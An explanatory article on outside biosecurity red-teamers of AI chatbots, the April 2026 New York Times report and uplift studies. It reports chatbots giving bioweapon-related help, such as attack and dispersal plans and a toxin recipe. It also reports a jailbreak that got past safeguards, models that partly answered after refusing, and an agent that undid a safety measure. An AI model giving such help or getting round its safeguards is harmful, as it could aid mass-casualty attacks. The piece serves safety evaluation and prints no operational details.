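# Biosecurity testers who went to The New York Times in April 2026, and what their case shows about testing AI models before release

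## What are outside biosecurity experts hired to do before a chatbot is released?

A chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to write answers from a vast body of text, much of it about biology. A model that can help a student work out why an experiment failed could give similar help to someone trying to make a weapon. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) gives this overlap as the reason for testing. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and its competitors therefore bring in specialists in biosecurity, the field concerned with preventing the misuse of biology, to examine their models. An outside tester is a person or organisation that does this without being on the company's staff. Much of the work is pre-release testing, done before the public can use the model.

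Most of this work is also confidential. A wide readership learned of it on 29 April 2026, when The New York Times reported in *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) that some of the experts AI companies enlist had shared chatbot conversations about biological weapons.

### From snapshot to release

Developers first train a model on a large body of text, a stage called pre-training. In post-training, they teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. They save versions of the model along the way, called snapshots. Before launch, they add filters that catch dangerous questions or answers, monitoring of how people use the product, and controls on accounts. These protections and the trained refusals are the model's safeguards.

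Outside testers usually start work while the company can still change the model. Before OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, launched GPT-4o in 2024, more than 100 outside testers worked on the model, some of them for several months, according to OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). They had access to a series of snapshots of the model at different stages of training, with safeguards that were more finished in some than in others. Each finding therefore applies to the snapshot they tested. The released version may be safer, perhaps because the company fixed what the tester found, or it may differ in ways that no outsider has checked.

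The company decides when to launch. OpenAI grades how dangerous a model's abilities are under its internal policy, the Preparedness Framework. A model graded "High" needs safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk before public release, and one graded "Critical" needs them before development continues. The company considers outside testers' results alongside its own in making that judgement. At launch, it publishes a system card, which describes the model's tests, risks and safeguards, and often summarises what the outside testers found.

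### Four kinds of outside work

People called "testers" see very different things. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) divides the company's outside assessments into independent evaluation, review of methods and expert probing, and treats red-teaming as a separate activity. Other companies categorize this work differently.

In an independent evaluation, the outside team brings its own test and reaches its own conclusion. One such test is the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions on practical virology from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. For the evaluations of GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI gave outside teams secure access to early snapshots, some of its own results and, where the work required it, versions with fewer safeguards. It also offered some teams the option of having no record kept of their exchanges with the model. Several teams could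 read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers, which can expose a model that is deliberately underperforming. The team gives OpenAI its finding about a particular ability, and may also publish its own report once OpenAI has reviewed and approved it.

Experts hired to review a company's methods may not test the model themselves. When OpenAI prepared gpt-oss, a model whose files anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous a hostile user could make it by retraining it. Few outsiders have the computing resources to test this, so OpenAI ran the experiment itself and asked outside assessors to criticise it. Over several weeks, the assessors received records of the test runs and details of the retraining, then made recommendations. OpenAI adopted some and published its reasons for rejecting the rest. This arrangement lets outsiders examine work they could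 not repeat, but they depend on the company for the evidence.

In expert probing, specialists question the model and can follow up on unexpected replies, which a fixed list of questions doesn't allow. For GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can carry out tasks on a computer, OpenAI asked a panel of specialists to invent biological scenarios and work through them with the model from beginning to end. The panel used a helpful-only model, a version trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. In surveys afterwards, the specialists scored how much the model would help an expert like themselves and how much it would help a novice, and noted where it gave step-by-step help and where it only summarised. An obvious weakness of this method is that experts have to guess what a novice could do with the answers.

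Red-teaming means playing the adversary to find out how a model or its safeguards fail. The term comes from military exercises and reached AI through computer security, according to an account of a workshop on AI testing by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, 2025). Typically, the red-teamer receives a model with its safeguards on and a description of what the model must not do, then tries one approach after another to make it do those things. The company can use the failures the red-teamer finds to repair the safeguards and write new tests.

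CSET found the line between red-teaming and measuring what a model can do "particularly unclear", and many people use the terms interchangeably. Anthropic's early biological "red teaming", for instance, was largely an attempt to measure what the model knew, so it had much in common with what OpenAI now calls expert probing. Which version of the model the tester had and what the company wanted to learn matter more than the label.

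OpenAI offers to pay all its outside assessors, in money or in free use of its models, and says that payment doesn't depend on the result. Some decline payment, but all assessors sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids them to reveal specified information without permission.

### Why testers switch the safeguards off

When a model refuses to answer, a tester learns very little about what it knows, because it may be unable to answer or may have learned not to. If it is able to, the public's safety depends on safeguards that can fail. Biosecurity testers therefore use a version without safeguards to find out how much help the model could give, and a version with them to find out how much of that help still gets through. OpenAI had outside organisations test GPT-5 both ways. CSET suggests that any exercise meant to judge safeguards should perhaps always include a version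 without them as a comparison.

The result of testing a model without its safeguards matters even more if people can download the model, because anyone with the files can try to train it to stop refusing requests. This concern prompted the gpt-oss review.

An alarming answer from a helpful-only model is therefore evidence of the model's ability, but not of whether the public product would have refused. If the finished product gives such an answer, that is evidence that the safeguards let something through, though the answer may not have been much help to anyone. Specialists use the term "uplift" for how much more likely someone is to succeed with the model's help than with the other means available, such as a search engine or a library. Measuring uplift takes an experiment with a comparison group. In 2023 the research organisation RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific ran a small one,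 in which some teams used a language model to plan an attack on paper and others had only the internet.

Reassuring results also need careful interpretation. Language models can answer the same question differently each time, so one refusal or one mistake proves little. Gryphon's testers therefore asked each question at least ten times. CSET points out that red-teaming can prove that a model has a weakness but not that it has none, however long the testing goes on.

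### Who the testers are

Some outside experts are academics who work under individual contracts. David Relman, a Stanford University microbiologist who has advised the US government on biological threats, tested a chatbot before its release for a company he has not named. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI.

Others work for specialist organisations such as SecureBio and Gryphon Scientific, which can put several people on a problem and build tests that outlast a single contract. The rest work for government institutes. OpenAI works with the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and in August 2024 it signed voluntary agreements on research and testing with both, then called AI Safety Institutes.

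Few people are qualified because the job requires an unusual mix of knowledge. A virologist can tell whether a laboratory instruction is correct. But in *Written Statement by Rocco Casagrande, PhD, Executive Chair of Gryphon Scientific* (2023), Casagrande told a US Senate forum that making a pathogen is only part of making a weapon, and that a scientific career offers no formal training in much of the rest. His firm used staff with advanced degrees in virology or microbiology and decades of experience in biosecurity. Testers must also learn how to get the best out of a language model, which takes more than 100 hours of close work with the model for each subject, according to Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023).

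Companies also need testers they can trust, because a good set of test questions shows what an attacker would need to know, and accurate answers are even more dangerous. Both are information hazards, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm. Companies therefore look for people who already have a record of handling such material, and they restrict and log access to unreleased models.

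A meeting in November 2023 gives some idea of how small the field was. The Center for Health Security (2023), a biosecurity institute at Johns Hopkins University, brought together 51 people to discuss AI and biology. They included staff from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, officials from at least six parts of the US government, and researchers from Gryphon, RAND and MIT. The attendees were not a full count of the field, which has grown since. But a few experts still sell their services to a few companies, so a tester who falls out with one client has few others to turn to.

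### The first tests, and a box at the White House

Gryphon began testing language models in February 2023, after Anthropic approached it. Its staff wrote several dozen questions covering every stage of a biological attack, from choosing an agent to releasing it, and focused on the gaps in knowledge most likely to stop an attacker. The models often made mistakes or invented things, but they answered almost every question accurately at least some of the time, and a few critical ones nearly always. Casagrande and his colleagues then asked more than a dozen questions 10,000 times, using versions that imitated the models of several months or a year earlier. These versions did significantly worse. Casagrande took this to mean that the errors were temporary, and that a study a year earlier would probably have found little risk.

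Anthropic published a summary of its testing in July 2023, after six months and more than 150 hours of work with biosecurity experts. The experts used a secure connection to the model without the monitoring that applied to the public version. Semafor's *Why AI-assisted bioterrorism became a top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic* (2023) identified Gryphon as the firm that did the testing. Anthropic reported that the model sometimes produced expert-level knowledge, though not often in most of the areas examined. It judged the added danger "likely small" at that point but growing fast, and said that changes in training and new filters had reduced the harmful answers. However, Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley of George Mason University, who has interviewed former weapons scientists from the United States and the Soviet Union, told Semafor that a chatbot could not replace practical skill learned in a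 laboratory.

The best-known episode of that year was a demonstration at the White House. According to The New York Times, Esvelt asked ChatGPT for help assembling a pathogen capable of killing on a large scale and received accurate instructions, including a list of materials to order. He then filled a box with test tubes holding the separate components, and a colleague, whom the newspaper does not name, took it to a White House meeting about biological risks. *AI Is Making It Easier to Build a Biological Weapon* (Hiebert, 2025) credits the demonstration to Rocco Casagrande, the head of Gryphon and a former United Nations weapons inspector, who carried a small container of a dozen ingredients into a White House briefing in early 2023.

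The two accounts fit together if Casagrande was the unnamed colleague, so that Esvelt prepared the box and Casagrande delivered it. That is a fairly safe inference, because it would be a strange coincidence if two men had separately got such boxes to the White House in the same year. The accounts conflict over the chatbot, which was ChatGPT in the newspaper's version and Claude in Hiebert's. Casagrande's firm was testing Claude for Anthropic during those months, which may be why Claude appears in Hiebert's account, or both chatbots may have been involved. The Times had Esvelt himself as a source, so its version deserves more weight on this point.

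The demonstration showed that a chatbot could tell an expert what to buy and that the expert could then get it. A professional genetic engineer had packed the box, and the pieces were still unassembled. Hiebert's conclusion that the stunt confirmed anyone with an internet connection can now conceivably make a weapon of mass destruction goes well beyond that evidence. Casagrande was more careful that December, telling the Senate forum that nobody had yet run a large enough experiment to establish how much these models would help an attacker.

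## What did the experts reveal in April 2026, and what did they withhold?

In April 2026, Esvelt and other scientists took their evidence to The New York Times. For Gabriel J.X. Dance's article *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons*, Relman described a test he had carried out under a confidentiality agreement. Esvelt shared his conversations with several chatbots, and a scientist in the Midwest, who asked for anonymity, shared one more. The newspaper also questioned two chatbots itself.

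The article contains few exact dates, but the order of events was roughly this:

- Summer 2025: Relman tests an unreleased chatbot for the company that makes it.
- Some time after the test: the company adds safeguards to the product.
- The months before publication: experts share more than a dozen chatbot conversations with the newspaper.
- 3 April 2026: a photographer takes Relman's portrait in his Palo Alto office, so by then he was evidently willing to appear under his own name.
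- 29 April 2026: The New York Times publishes the article.

Seven to ten months therefore passed between Relman's test and the article. The company could have changed its product several times in that time, and the model he described may no longer be in use.

### Relman's account of a confidential test

Relman is a physician as well as a microbiologist, so he is well placed to judge whether a change to a pathogen would defeat the usual treatments. His profile at Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute, where he is a senior fellow, lists him as chief of infectious diseases at the veterans' health care system in Palo Alto. He was also science co-director of Stanford's Center for International Security and Cooperation from 2013 to 2017.

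Relman was at home on his laptop one evening when the chatbot explained how to modify an infamous pathogen so that it would resist known treatments, and how someone might release it. It identified a security lapse in a large public transit system and gave a plan for causing as many casualties as possible with little chance of getting caught. Relman told The New York Times that the chatbot was "answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it". He was so shaken that he went for a walk.

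According to Relman, the chatbot supplied some of the questions as well as the answers. This bears on a common doubt about expert testing, which is that a model that answers a specialist well may be of little use to someone who doesn't know what to ask. But the newspaper printed none of the exchange, so readers can't judge how far Relman's own questions had led the chatbot to raise new ones.

It is also unclear whether the model's safeguards were on. If they were, they failed badly; otherwise, the company might have planned all along to add them before launch. Dance writes only that the company hired Relman to "pressure-test" the product, which could mean either.

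Relman said the company added some safeguards after his testing, but he felt they were insufficient. This is his most serious charge against the company, and outsiders cannot check it because the article does not describe the new safeguards or how he assessed them. He may have tried the product again or relied on what the company told him. His opinion still deserves some weight because he knew more about the model than any reader does.

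Relman did not name the company that hired him, so it has not had to answer him in public. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all commented to the newspaper, but only about conversations that other people had shared, so their appearance in the article does not show who hired him.

### Esvelt's conversations

Esvelt's evidence differs in that the newspaper could read it. Dance describes at least four of his conversations. In one, ChatGPT gave information about using a weather balloon to spread biological material over an American city. In another, Gemini listed five pathogens that could harm the cattle industry and estimated the economic damage from each. A separate conversation with Gemini was about getting a biological weapon through airport security. Claude produced a recipe for a new toxin to sterilise rodents, which Esvelt said a biologist could fairly easily adapt to people.

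Several details suggest that these conversations did not come out of Esvelt's consulting for Anthropic and OpenAI. Two of the four were with Gemini, and the newspaper reports no tie between Esvelt and Google. Dance presents the conversations as part of Esvelt's probing of leading chatbots since 2023. ChatGPT's safeguards also worked, at least for a while. It warned repeatedly about the dangers and declined to model how biological material would disperse, before going on to model the spread of pollen over a large western city. A helpful-only model would not normally have objected.

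Google's spokesperson said the Gemini conversations came from an earlier model. That supports the view that Esvelt was using an ordinary product, but it also means some of the evidence was out of date when the article appeared.

Esvelt sometimes approached the chatbots in an invented role, but often he played a version of himself, a scientist exploring virology. The chatbots were answering someone who wrote like an expert, so the results are weak evidence of what a novice would have received. They do show that companies have trouble distinguishing a dangerous user from a legitimate researcher who asks similar questions. In September 2026, Dustin Volz reported in the Times article *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that Anthropic had stopped several scientists from using its models for research that could have helped develop biological weapons. The company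 could not determine whether their purpose was legitimate.

The transcripts show that public chatbots sometimes gave such answers, but not how often. The scientists chose which conversations to share, and the article gives no count of the attempts that ended in a refusal. A dozen alarming conversations out of twenty would be much more worrying than a dozen out of several thousand.

### The scientist in the Midwest

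The anonymous scientist used Deep Research, a Google tool that gathers material and writes long reports. He asked it how to make a virus that had once caused a pandemic, and it returned 8,000 words on how to acquire and assemble the genetic pieces. He told The New York Times that the answer was not entirely accurate but could still have significantly helped someone with malicious intent. A Google spokesperson said the company's newest models would no longer answer this request.

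He asked for anonymity because he feared professional reprisal. Dance does not say from whom, but it could be an employer, a funder or an AI company that might otherwise hire him. His reason was different from Relman's, since the article mentions no confidentiality agreement in his case. Because he is anonymous, readers can't look up his qualifications or find out whether he has worked for one of Google's competitors.

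### What the newspaper tried for itself

The newspaper's own tests were small, but they did not depend on anyone who had worked for an AI company. In the first, it tried a standard jailbreak, a request worded to get past a model's safeguards, and ChatGPT discussed details of the virus at the centre of the White House demonstration.

The second test followed up Esvelt's claim that Anthropic had adjusted Claude's filters so that it would refuse to discuss a particular threat to agriculture. When the newspaper asked about the same microbe, Claude refused certain questions but suggested continuing with an earlier version. That version went into detail about the conditions in which the microbe could destroy thousands of acres of an important crop. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, said that offering the older model was intentional, because older models were less likely to provide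 harmful information. That may be true in general, but in this test the older model gave information that the newer one had withheld.

Neither test could show how reliably the chatbots would respond this way, and the article doesn't give the number of attempts. The newspaper showed the scientists' transcripts to seven specialists in virology and biosecurity for assessment. It is suing one of the companies, OpenAI, for copyright infringement, which OpenAI denies, and it disclosed the lawsuit in the article.

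| Source | Model | Open to the public? | Known tie to an AI company | Left out of print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relman | Not named | No, the test came before release | The model's maker hired him | The company, the pathogen and other specifics of the plan |
| Esvelt | ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude | Yes, as Dance presents them | Has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI | Conversations he thought too dangerous to share; the names of the pathogens |
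| Scientist in the Midwest | Google's Deep Research | Yes | None reported | His name, the virus and the instructions |
| The newspaper | ChatGPT and two versions of Claude | Yes | None as a tester; it is suing OpenAI | The jailbreaking method, the virus, the microbe and the crop |

### How the accounts became one story

Many people who saw only a summary will have read that testers hired by AI companies gave the newspaper their confidential transcripts. *Yet another scare* (2026), in the Canadian investment magazine Mugglehead, is the plainest example, reporting that experts including Relman "handed over transcripts from safety tests". The OECD's *AI Chatbots Provide Instructions for Creating Biological Weapons* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an international database of AI incidents, attributes the conversations to security experts "hired by AI companies" and doesn't mention that some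 of them may have been working independently.

The original article makes this mistake easy to make. It opens with Relman's test, then introduces him as one of a small group of experts whom AI companies enlist to check their products. In the next sentence, Dance writes that "some" have shared more than a dozen conversations revealing what "even publicly available models" can do. Read strictly, "some" refers to members of that group, possibly including the scientist in the Midwest. But people who once worked for a company did not necessarily hand over what they saw while working for it. Dance links the shared conversations to models that anyone could use, and never says Relman's transcript was among them.

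The article's attributions also suggest that Relman described his test but did not share the transcript. Dance attributes the chatbot's plan for an attack to Relman ("Relman said"), but cites the transcripts for claims about the shared conversations ("the transcripts show"). Relman also refused to name the chatbot, so it would have been odd for him to hand over the transcript, though he could have removed anything that identified the company.

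Other accounts blur the distinction between the shared transcripts and pre-release testing less obviously. The University of Virginia's *This week in AIxBio (April 30, 2026)* said that scientists "who red-team leading chatbots" had shared the transcripts. That is a defensible description of the scientists, but it suggests that the transcripts came from their red-teaming contracts. SFist, a San Francisco news site, correctly referred to chatbots "on the market", then wrote that one chatbot Relman had tested "went further", without explaining that he tested it before release. *how to solve ai biosecurity*, a long essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, introduced its quotations as the newspaper's findings from transcripts that scientists had shared. It then quoted Esvelt's examples followed by Relman's account, without saying that the second passage concerned another person and an unreleased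 model.

The mistake is unfair to Relman because it implies that he broke his agreement by sharing confidential records. It also makes the public chatbots look worse than the evidence supports. The most frightening answer in the article, the plan for an attack on a transit system, came from a model the public could not yet use, and nobody has shown that the released version would give the same answer.

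### Why they spoke, and what they kept back

Esvelt and other scientists told the newspaper that they worried about giving attackers a road map, but hoped that public scrutiny would push companies to make their products safer. Esvelt also argued that companies depend on outsiders to find such problems: "Anything where there isn't an expert warning them, they can't fix." By his account, a warning can work, since Anthropic changed Claude's filters for the agricultural threat, although it is unclear how the company learned of the problem. He wants the industry to block a wider range of biological information and give it only to approved users, and he presumably chose to show the newspaper conversations that supported this policy.

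The article does not include Relman's reasons for speaking. An obvious guess is that his dissatisfaction with the safeguards motivated him.

The scientists may also have gone to a newspaper partly because the US government had fewer biosecurity specialists for them to approach, though none of them gave this as a reason. The New York Times reported that several leading biosecurity experts, including the top scientist on the National Security Council, had left the executive branch in 2025 and that the administration had not replaced them. Budget requests for biodefence had fallen by nearly half. A White House official replied that some staff there and at several agencies were still working on biodefence.

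The experts withheld a good deal. Readers can identify only about five of the more than a dozen conversations, and the article quotes only short fragments of those. Esvelt thought some of his other chats were too dangerous to share. Dance does not make clear whether Esvelt also kept these from the newspaper or only asked it not to print them.

Because he feared inspiring an attack, Relman asked the newspaper not to print the pathogen's name and other specifics, which suggests that its reporter knew them. He would not say which chatbot he had tested, citing his confidentiality agreement with its maker. Futurism, a technology news site, mistakenly reported that he had kept both the pathogen and the company secret for fear of an attack.

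Leaving out the pathogen's name protects the public by keeping dangerous information from spreading, and readers lose very little. Withholding the company's name protects the company instead. That name wouldn't help anyone plan an attack, but without it, customers can't ask the company what it changed after Relman's test, and other experts don't know which product to check.

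## Did the conversations show a real danger?

As far as the newspaper reported, no company denied that its chatbot had written the answers in the transcripts, but the companies said the answers were not dangerous. The experts who read the transcripts for the newspaper were more worried, mainly about what a trained biologist could do with the answers.

The transcripts can't settle this argument because they show what a chatbot wrote, not what anyone could have done with it. Experiments published in 2026 are more useful, and suggest that chatbots make beginners much better at answering questions about laboratory work and perhaps slightly better at doing it. Researchers have barely measured the effect on skilled people, the group that worried the reviewers most.

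### The companies' replies and the reviewers' verdicts

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told The New York Times that the chats lacked the detail someone would need to cause harm. OpenAI's spokesperson said the weather-balloon conversation did not "meaningfully increase someone's ability to cause real-world harm". Google said its biology experts had reviewed the Gemini chats, which came from an older model, and found the information public and harmless. Sanderford, replying for Anthropic about the toxin recipe, distinguished "plausible-sounding text" from what a person would need to act. This objection is fair because a recipe can sound plausible and still fail in the laboratory.

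Google called the Gemini chats harmless, but also said its newest models would no longer answer the "more serious" requests, including the one for a virus protocol. These statements seem inconsistent, though a company can refuse harmless questions out of caution, and Sanderford said that Anthropic accepts some refusals of this kind.

The companies' formal risk assessments also describe a greater danger than their replies to the newspaper did. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) summarises several of them. Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training to pursue known kinds of biological weapon. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 in its "High" category for biology and chemistry. These assessments concern what a model could do without safeguards, so a particular chat may still have been harmless. But they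 make it hard for either company to argue that chatbots can't help an attacker.

The newspaper quoted three virology and biosecurity specialists by name. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called some of the proposed strategies for spreading infection "remarkably creative and realistic". Jens Kuhn, a specialist in biological weapons who used to work in a high-security American laboratory, thought the chats about logistics could help skilled biologists refine an attack. He said a major problem for experienced people is turning a virus into a weapon, which may be harder than making the virus. Casagrande had told the Senate forum much the same in 2023.

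Gustavo Palacios, a virus expert at Mount Sinai in Manhattan, was more sceptical. He compared viruses to the finest clocks and asked whether a do-it-yourself enthusiast could take a Swiss watch apart and put it back together. But he too was concerned about experienced people using AI.

The three disagree less than they seem to. Palacios and Kuhn could easily both be right, because Palacios doubts that an amateur could build a virus, while Kuhn is thinking of a professional who can already make one and needs help spreading it.

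### Why one alarming answer can't measure uplift

Researchers measure uplift by comparing the success rate of people who have the model with that of similar people who don't. Suppose 10 out of 100 people succeed at a task using only the internet, and 15 out of another 100 succeed using the internet and a chatbot. The chatbot has multiplied the success rate by 1.5. But about 10 of those 15 people would have succeeded anyway, and a reader can't tell from one person's conversation whether that person was among them.

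A transcript is like a single record from the chatbot group, with no second group for comparison. Also, nobody tested whether the plans in the newspaper's transcripts would work.

Even a well-measured ratio shows only part of the danger, which also depends on the original chance of success. Tripling a one-in-a-million chance makes it three in a million, which may still matter if many people try and one success could kill millions. The Times reported that there have been a few dozen fairly small biological attacks since 1970, and that most experts still consider a major catastrophe unlikely.

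Google's point that the information was already public implies that people without the chatbot could have got just as far with a search engine. That is quite believable for some answers, such as a list of well-known cattle diseases. But it doesn't follow from the information being public, because someone still has to find the right sources, notice which ones are wrong, fit the pieces together and work out why a step has failed. A chatbot may do part of that work. The article does not say whether Google's experts compared the chats with what a person could find unaided.

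In the article's one criminal case, police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a physician in 2025 and accused him of trying to extract ricin, a lethal toxin, for an Islamic State attack. The lead investigator told the newspaper that the doctor had sought advice from ChatGPT and Google's AI-powered search. OpenAI replied that, according to public reports, he had asked for information that was already accessible online. If the investigator is right, a would-be attacker has used chatbots, but this case also doesn't establish that they helped him make progress.

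### Beating virologists on a written test

The newspaper also cited a study in which ChatGPT outperformed 94% of expert virologists. The figure comes from SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which has 322 questions, some with images. Each question lists several statements, and the person or model must pick out all the correct ones, so lucky guesses are rare. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts averaged about 22%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use anything except language models and colleagues.

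Newer models have since overtaken the one behind the 94% figure. In April 2026, SecureBio tested an unreleased snapshot of GPT-5.5, which scored 52% and beat every expert who had taken the test. Gemini 3.1 Pro had already done the same.

These scores show that the models know a great deal about practical virology, but the test deliberately leaves out overtly hazardous material. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which accompanies a newer model that also scored near the top, interprets the result as evidence of knowledge relevant to risk, not of an ability to carry out an attack from beginning to end. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* adds that models have quickly reached the top of the public biology tests, and that these tests almost always miss some of the complications of real work. A model's own score also can't measure uplift, because the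 test doesn't involve a human user.

Zhang and colleagues gave beginners the Virology Capabilities Test and seven other sets of biology tasks, all done on a computer. Beginners could use several chatbots on some attempts and, for comparison, only the internet on others. On the virology test, they scored 5.1% with the internet alone and 27.7% with chatbots, which was higher than the experts' score. Across all the tasks, chatbots raised accuracy from about 5% to just over 17%. The study's headline figure is that beginners were 4.16 times more accurate with chatbots (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds. The ratio between the two overall accuracy rates is nearer 3.4.

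This is the best available evidence against the claim that chatbots only repeat what is on the internet, since the comparison group had the internet and did far worse. One exception fits the same explanation. On a long virology task, the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper in advance, and the chatbot users did no better than the others. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this removed the hardest part of the job, which was finding the paper. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions, so the virology result is weaker than the rest.

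The study has other limits. Only ten people, none with a science background, took the written tests, though each answered many questions. Some participants already had experience evaluating language models, which most beginners lack. The chatbots often scored higher alone than with a person using them. The main models, including OpenAI's o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, are now well behind the best models.

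### 153 beginners in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the comparison made in a real laboratory. Between June and August 2025, the research organisation Active Site gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience five tasks to attempt in 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks modelled the process of making a virus from its known genetic sequence.

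Researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use the internet and chatbots from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 had only the internet. Nobody taught either group how to do the tasks, and the staff who judged the results did not know who had used a chatbot. The main question was how many people would complete the three central tasks.

| Outcome in the trial by Hong and colleagues | With chatbots | Internet only | Ratio |
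|---|---|---|---|
| Three central tasks, as assumed in planning | 40.4% | 18.8% | 2.15 |
| Three central tasks, actual result | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) | 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62) |
| Growing cells, one of the three | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 |
| A typical task, estimated from all five | – | – | 1.42 (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62) |

Dividing 5.2% by 6.6% gives a ratio of 0.79, which, taken at face value, means chatbots made people about a fifth less likely to succeed. But the figure depends on just the nine people who finished. If two more chatbot users had finished, the ratio would have been 1.18 and the chatbots would have appeared to help.

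The confidence interval, which is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well, runs from 0.24 to 2.62. Chatbots might therefore cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than double it. If the true rate without a chatbot is 6.6%, the rate with one could be anywhere from under 2% to about 17%.

The tasks were much harder than the researchers had expected, so the trial was too small to answer its main question. If chatbots had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of producing a statistically significant result. If they had tripled the odds, the chance would have been 73%. The trial found no significant difference, but that is poor evidence that chatbots make no difference.

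The other results suggest a modest benefit. Chatbot users succeeded at growing cells more often, though the difference fell just short of the usual standard for significance, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. Hong and colleagues combined the evidence from all five tasks and estimated that chatbots make success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with an 85.5% probability of any benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less trust than a planned one, but it uses far more of the data and makes a very large benefit from these models look unlikely.

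Participants' experience helps explain the gap between this trial and the written tests. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single chatbot, presumably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching. On one of the harder tasks, the chatbots frequently recommended the wrong materials. An expert might have caught such mistakes, but a beginner often can't, which supports Palacios's doubts about the amateur watchmaker.

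This was probably the study "backed by AI companies" that the newspaper mentioned, because the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund it. The funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The trial left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one continuous project, so it does not show that even the successful ones could have made a virus independently. However, the models it used are old. Most sessions relied on the generation of Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and GPT-5 was available only for the last two weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that the best models could do.

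### People who already have the skills

The trial tested the kind of amateurs whom Palacios doubted, so it provides little evidence about the professionals who worried him and Kuhn. No public trial seems to have compared experienced biologists with and without a chatbot in a laboratory, so the evidence about them is mostly expert opinion and individual cases.

Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours talking with the GPT-5.5 snapshots. The model tended to offer general direction but withhold practical details. The scientists judged that this would probably limit how much the model could help novices, but that it might still help an experienced person choose a line of research and identify the main obstacles. In SecureBio's other tests, the model sometimes declined a request and then partly answered it, much as ChatGPT had done when Esvelt asked about dispersal.

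Skill in computing may also make up for some missing knowledge of biology. *Five Things* (2026), a biosecurity newsletter, described an experiment by AI engineer Kamile Lukosiute of the Centre for the Governance of AI, who had no experience in biology. Over a weekend in March 2026, she used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to undo a safety measure in Evo 2, an AI model for biology. The newsletter claimed in its heading that this "confirmed" that coding agents are a major biosecurity risk. That claim is too strong for a case study with one participant and no comparison group, done entirely on a computer.

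A more reassuring result came with GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026. OpenAI asked two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether a version without refusals would suggest new biological threats in response to simple, open-ended prompts. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes their verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. This doesn't necessarily contradict Relman's description of a chatbot that volunteered ideas, because an attack doesn't have to be scientifically novel. The plan he described involved a known pathogen and a security lapse in a transit system. OpenAI withheld the detailed findings as an information hazard, so outsiders can't check the experts' verdict any better than they can check Relman's.

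Not everyone agrees that skilled people are the main concern. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes a survey of over 100 national security specialists by the Institute for Security and Technology. Seventy per cent believed that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of someone developing a biological weapon, or will within two to three years. They thought the chief threat was that AI would make the work easier for less-skilled people and states. The survey measured opinion, so it can't fill the gap in the laboratory evidence.

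The five cases that Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 point more towards skilled users. The company had found them between the previous December and August. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026) lists them, and in general terms they were:

- work on making a virus spread more easily between people and evade the immune system, possibly linked to a state or military research group;
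- an attempt to adapt an animal virus to spread more easily between mammals;
- a large catalogue of natural toxins, with a system for making them more harmful;
- research into how a family of viruses resists immune defences;
- a project to redesign toxins to make them more dangerous.

Portside presents these as cases of people trying to do harm. Anthropic, which could not always tell whether the research was legitimate, was more cautious. In its report, as Bettelheim and Owens quote it, the company took the cases as evidence that "state actors of concern" are associated with significant research of this kind and routinely get around its access controls. It said they were not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats currently uplifted by Claude".

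Anthropic banned the accounts and used what it had learned to strengthen the safeguards on newer models. In these cases, people wanted Claude's help with worrying research, but they might have made similar progress without it. Portside points out that AI sped up only the knowledge side of the work, and that somebody would still have to grow and handle the pathogens. That is a serious obstacle for an amateur, but a state research group would probably already have a laboratory.

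### Which chatbots refuse

The newspaper mentioned but did not name a "new report" that found Google's latest model worse than other leading chatbots at refusing high-risk biological prompts. The best match is Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, the day before the article appeared. On one set of such prompts, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 59.2%, GPT-5.4 refused 75.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 95.4%. Meta's own new model, Muse Spark, refused the most, at 98.0%.

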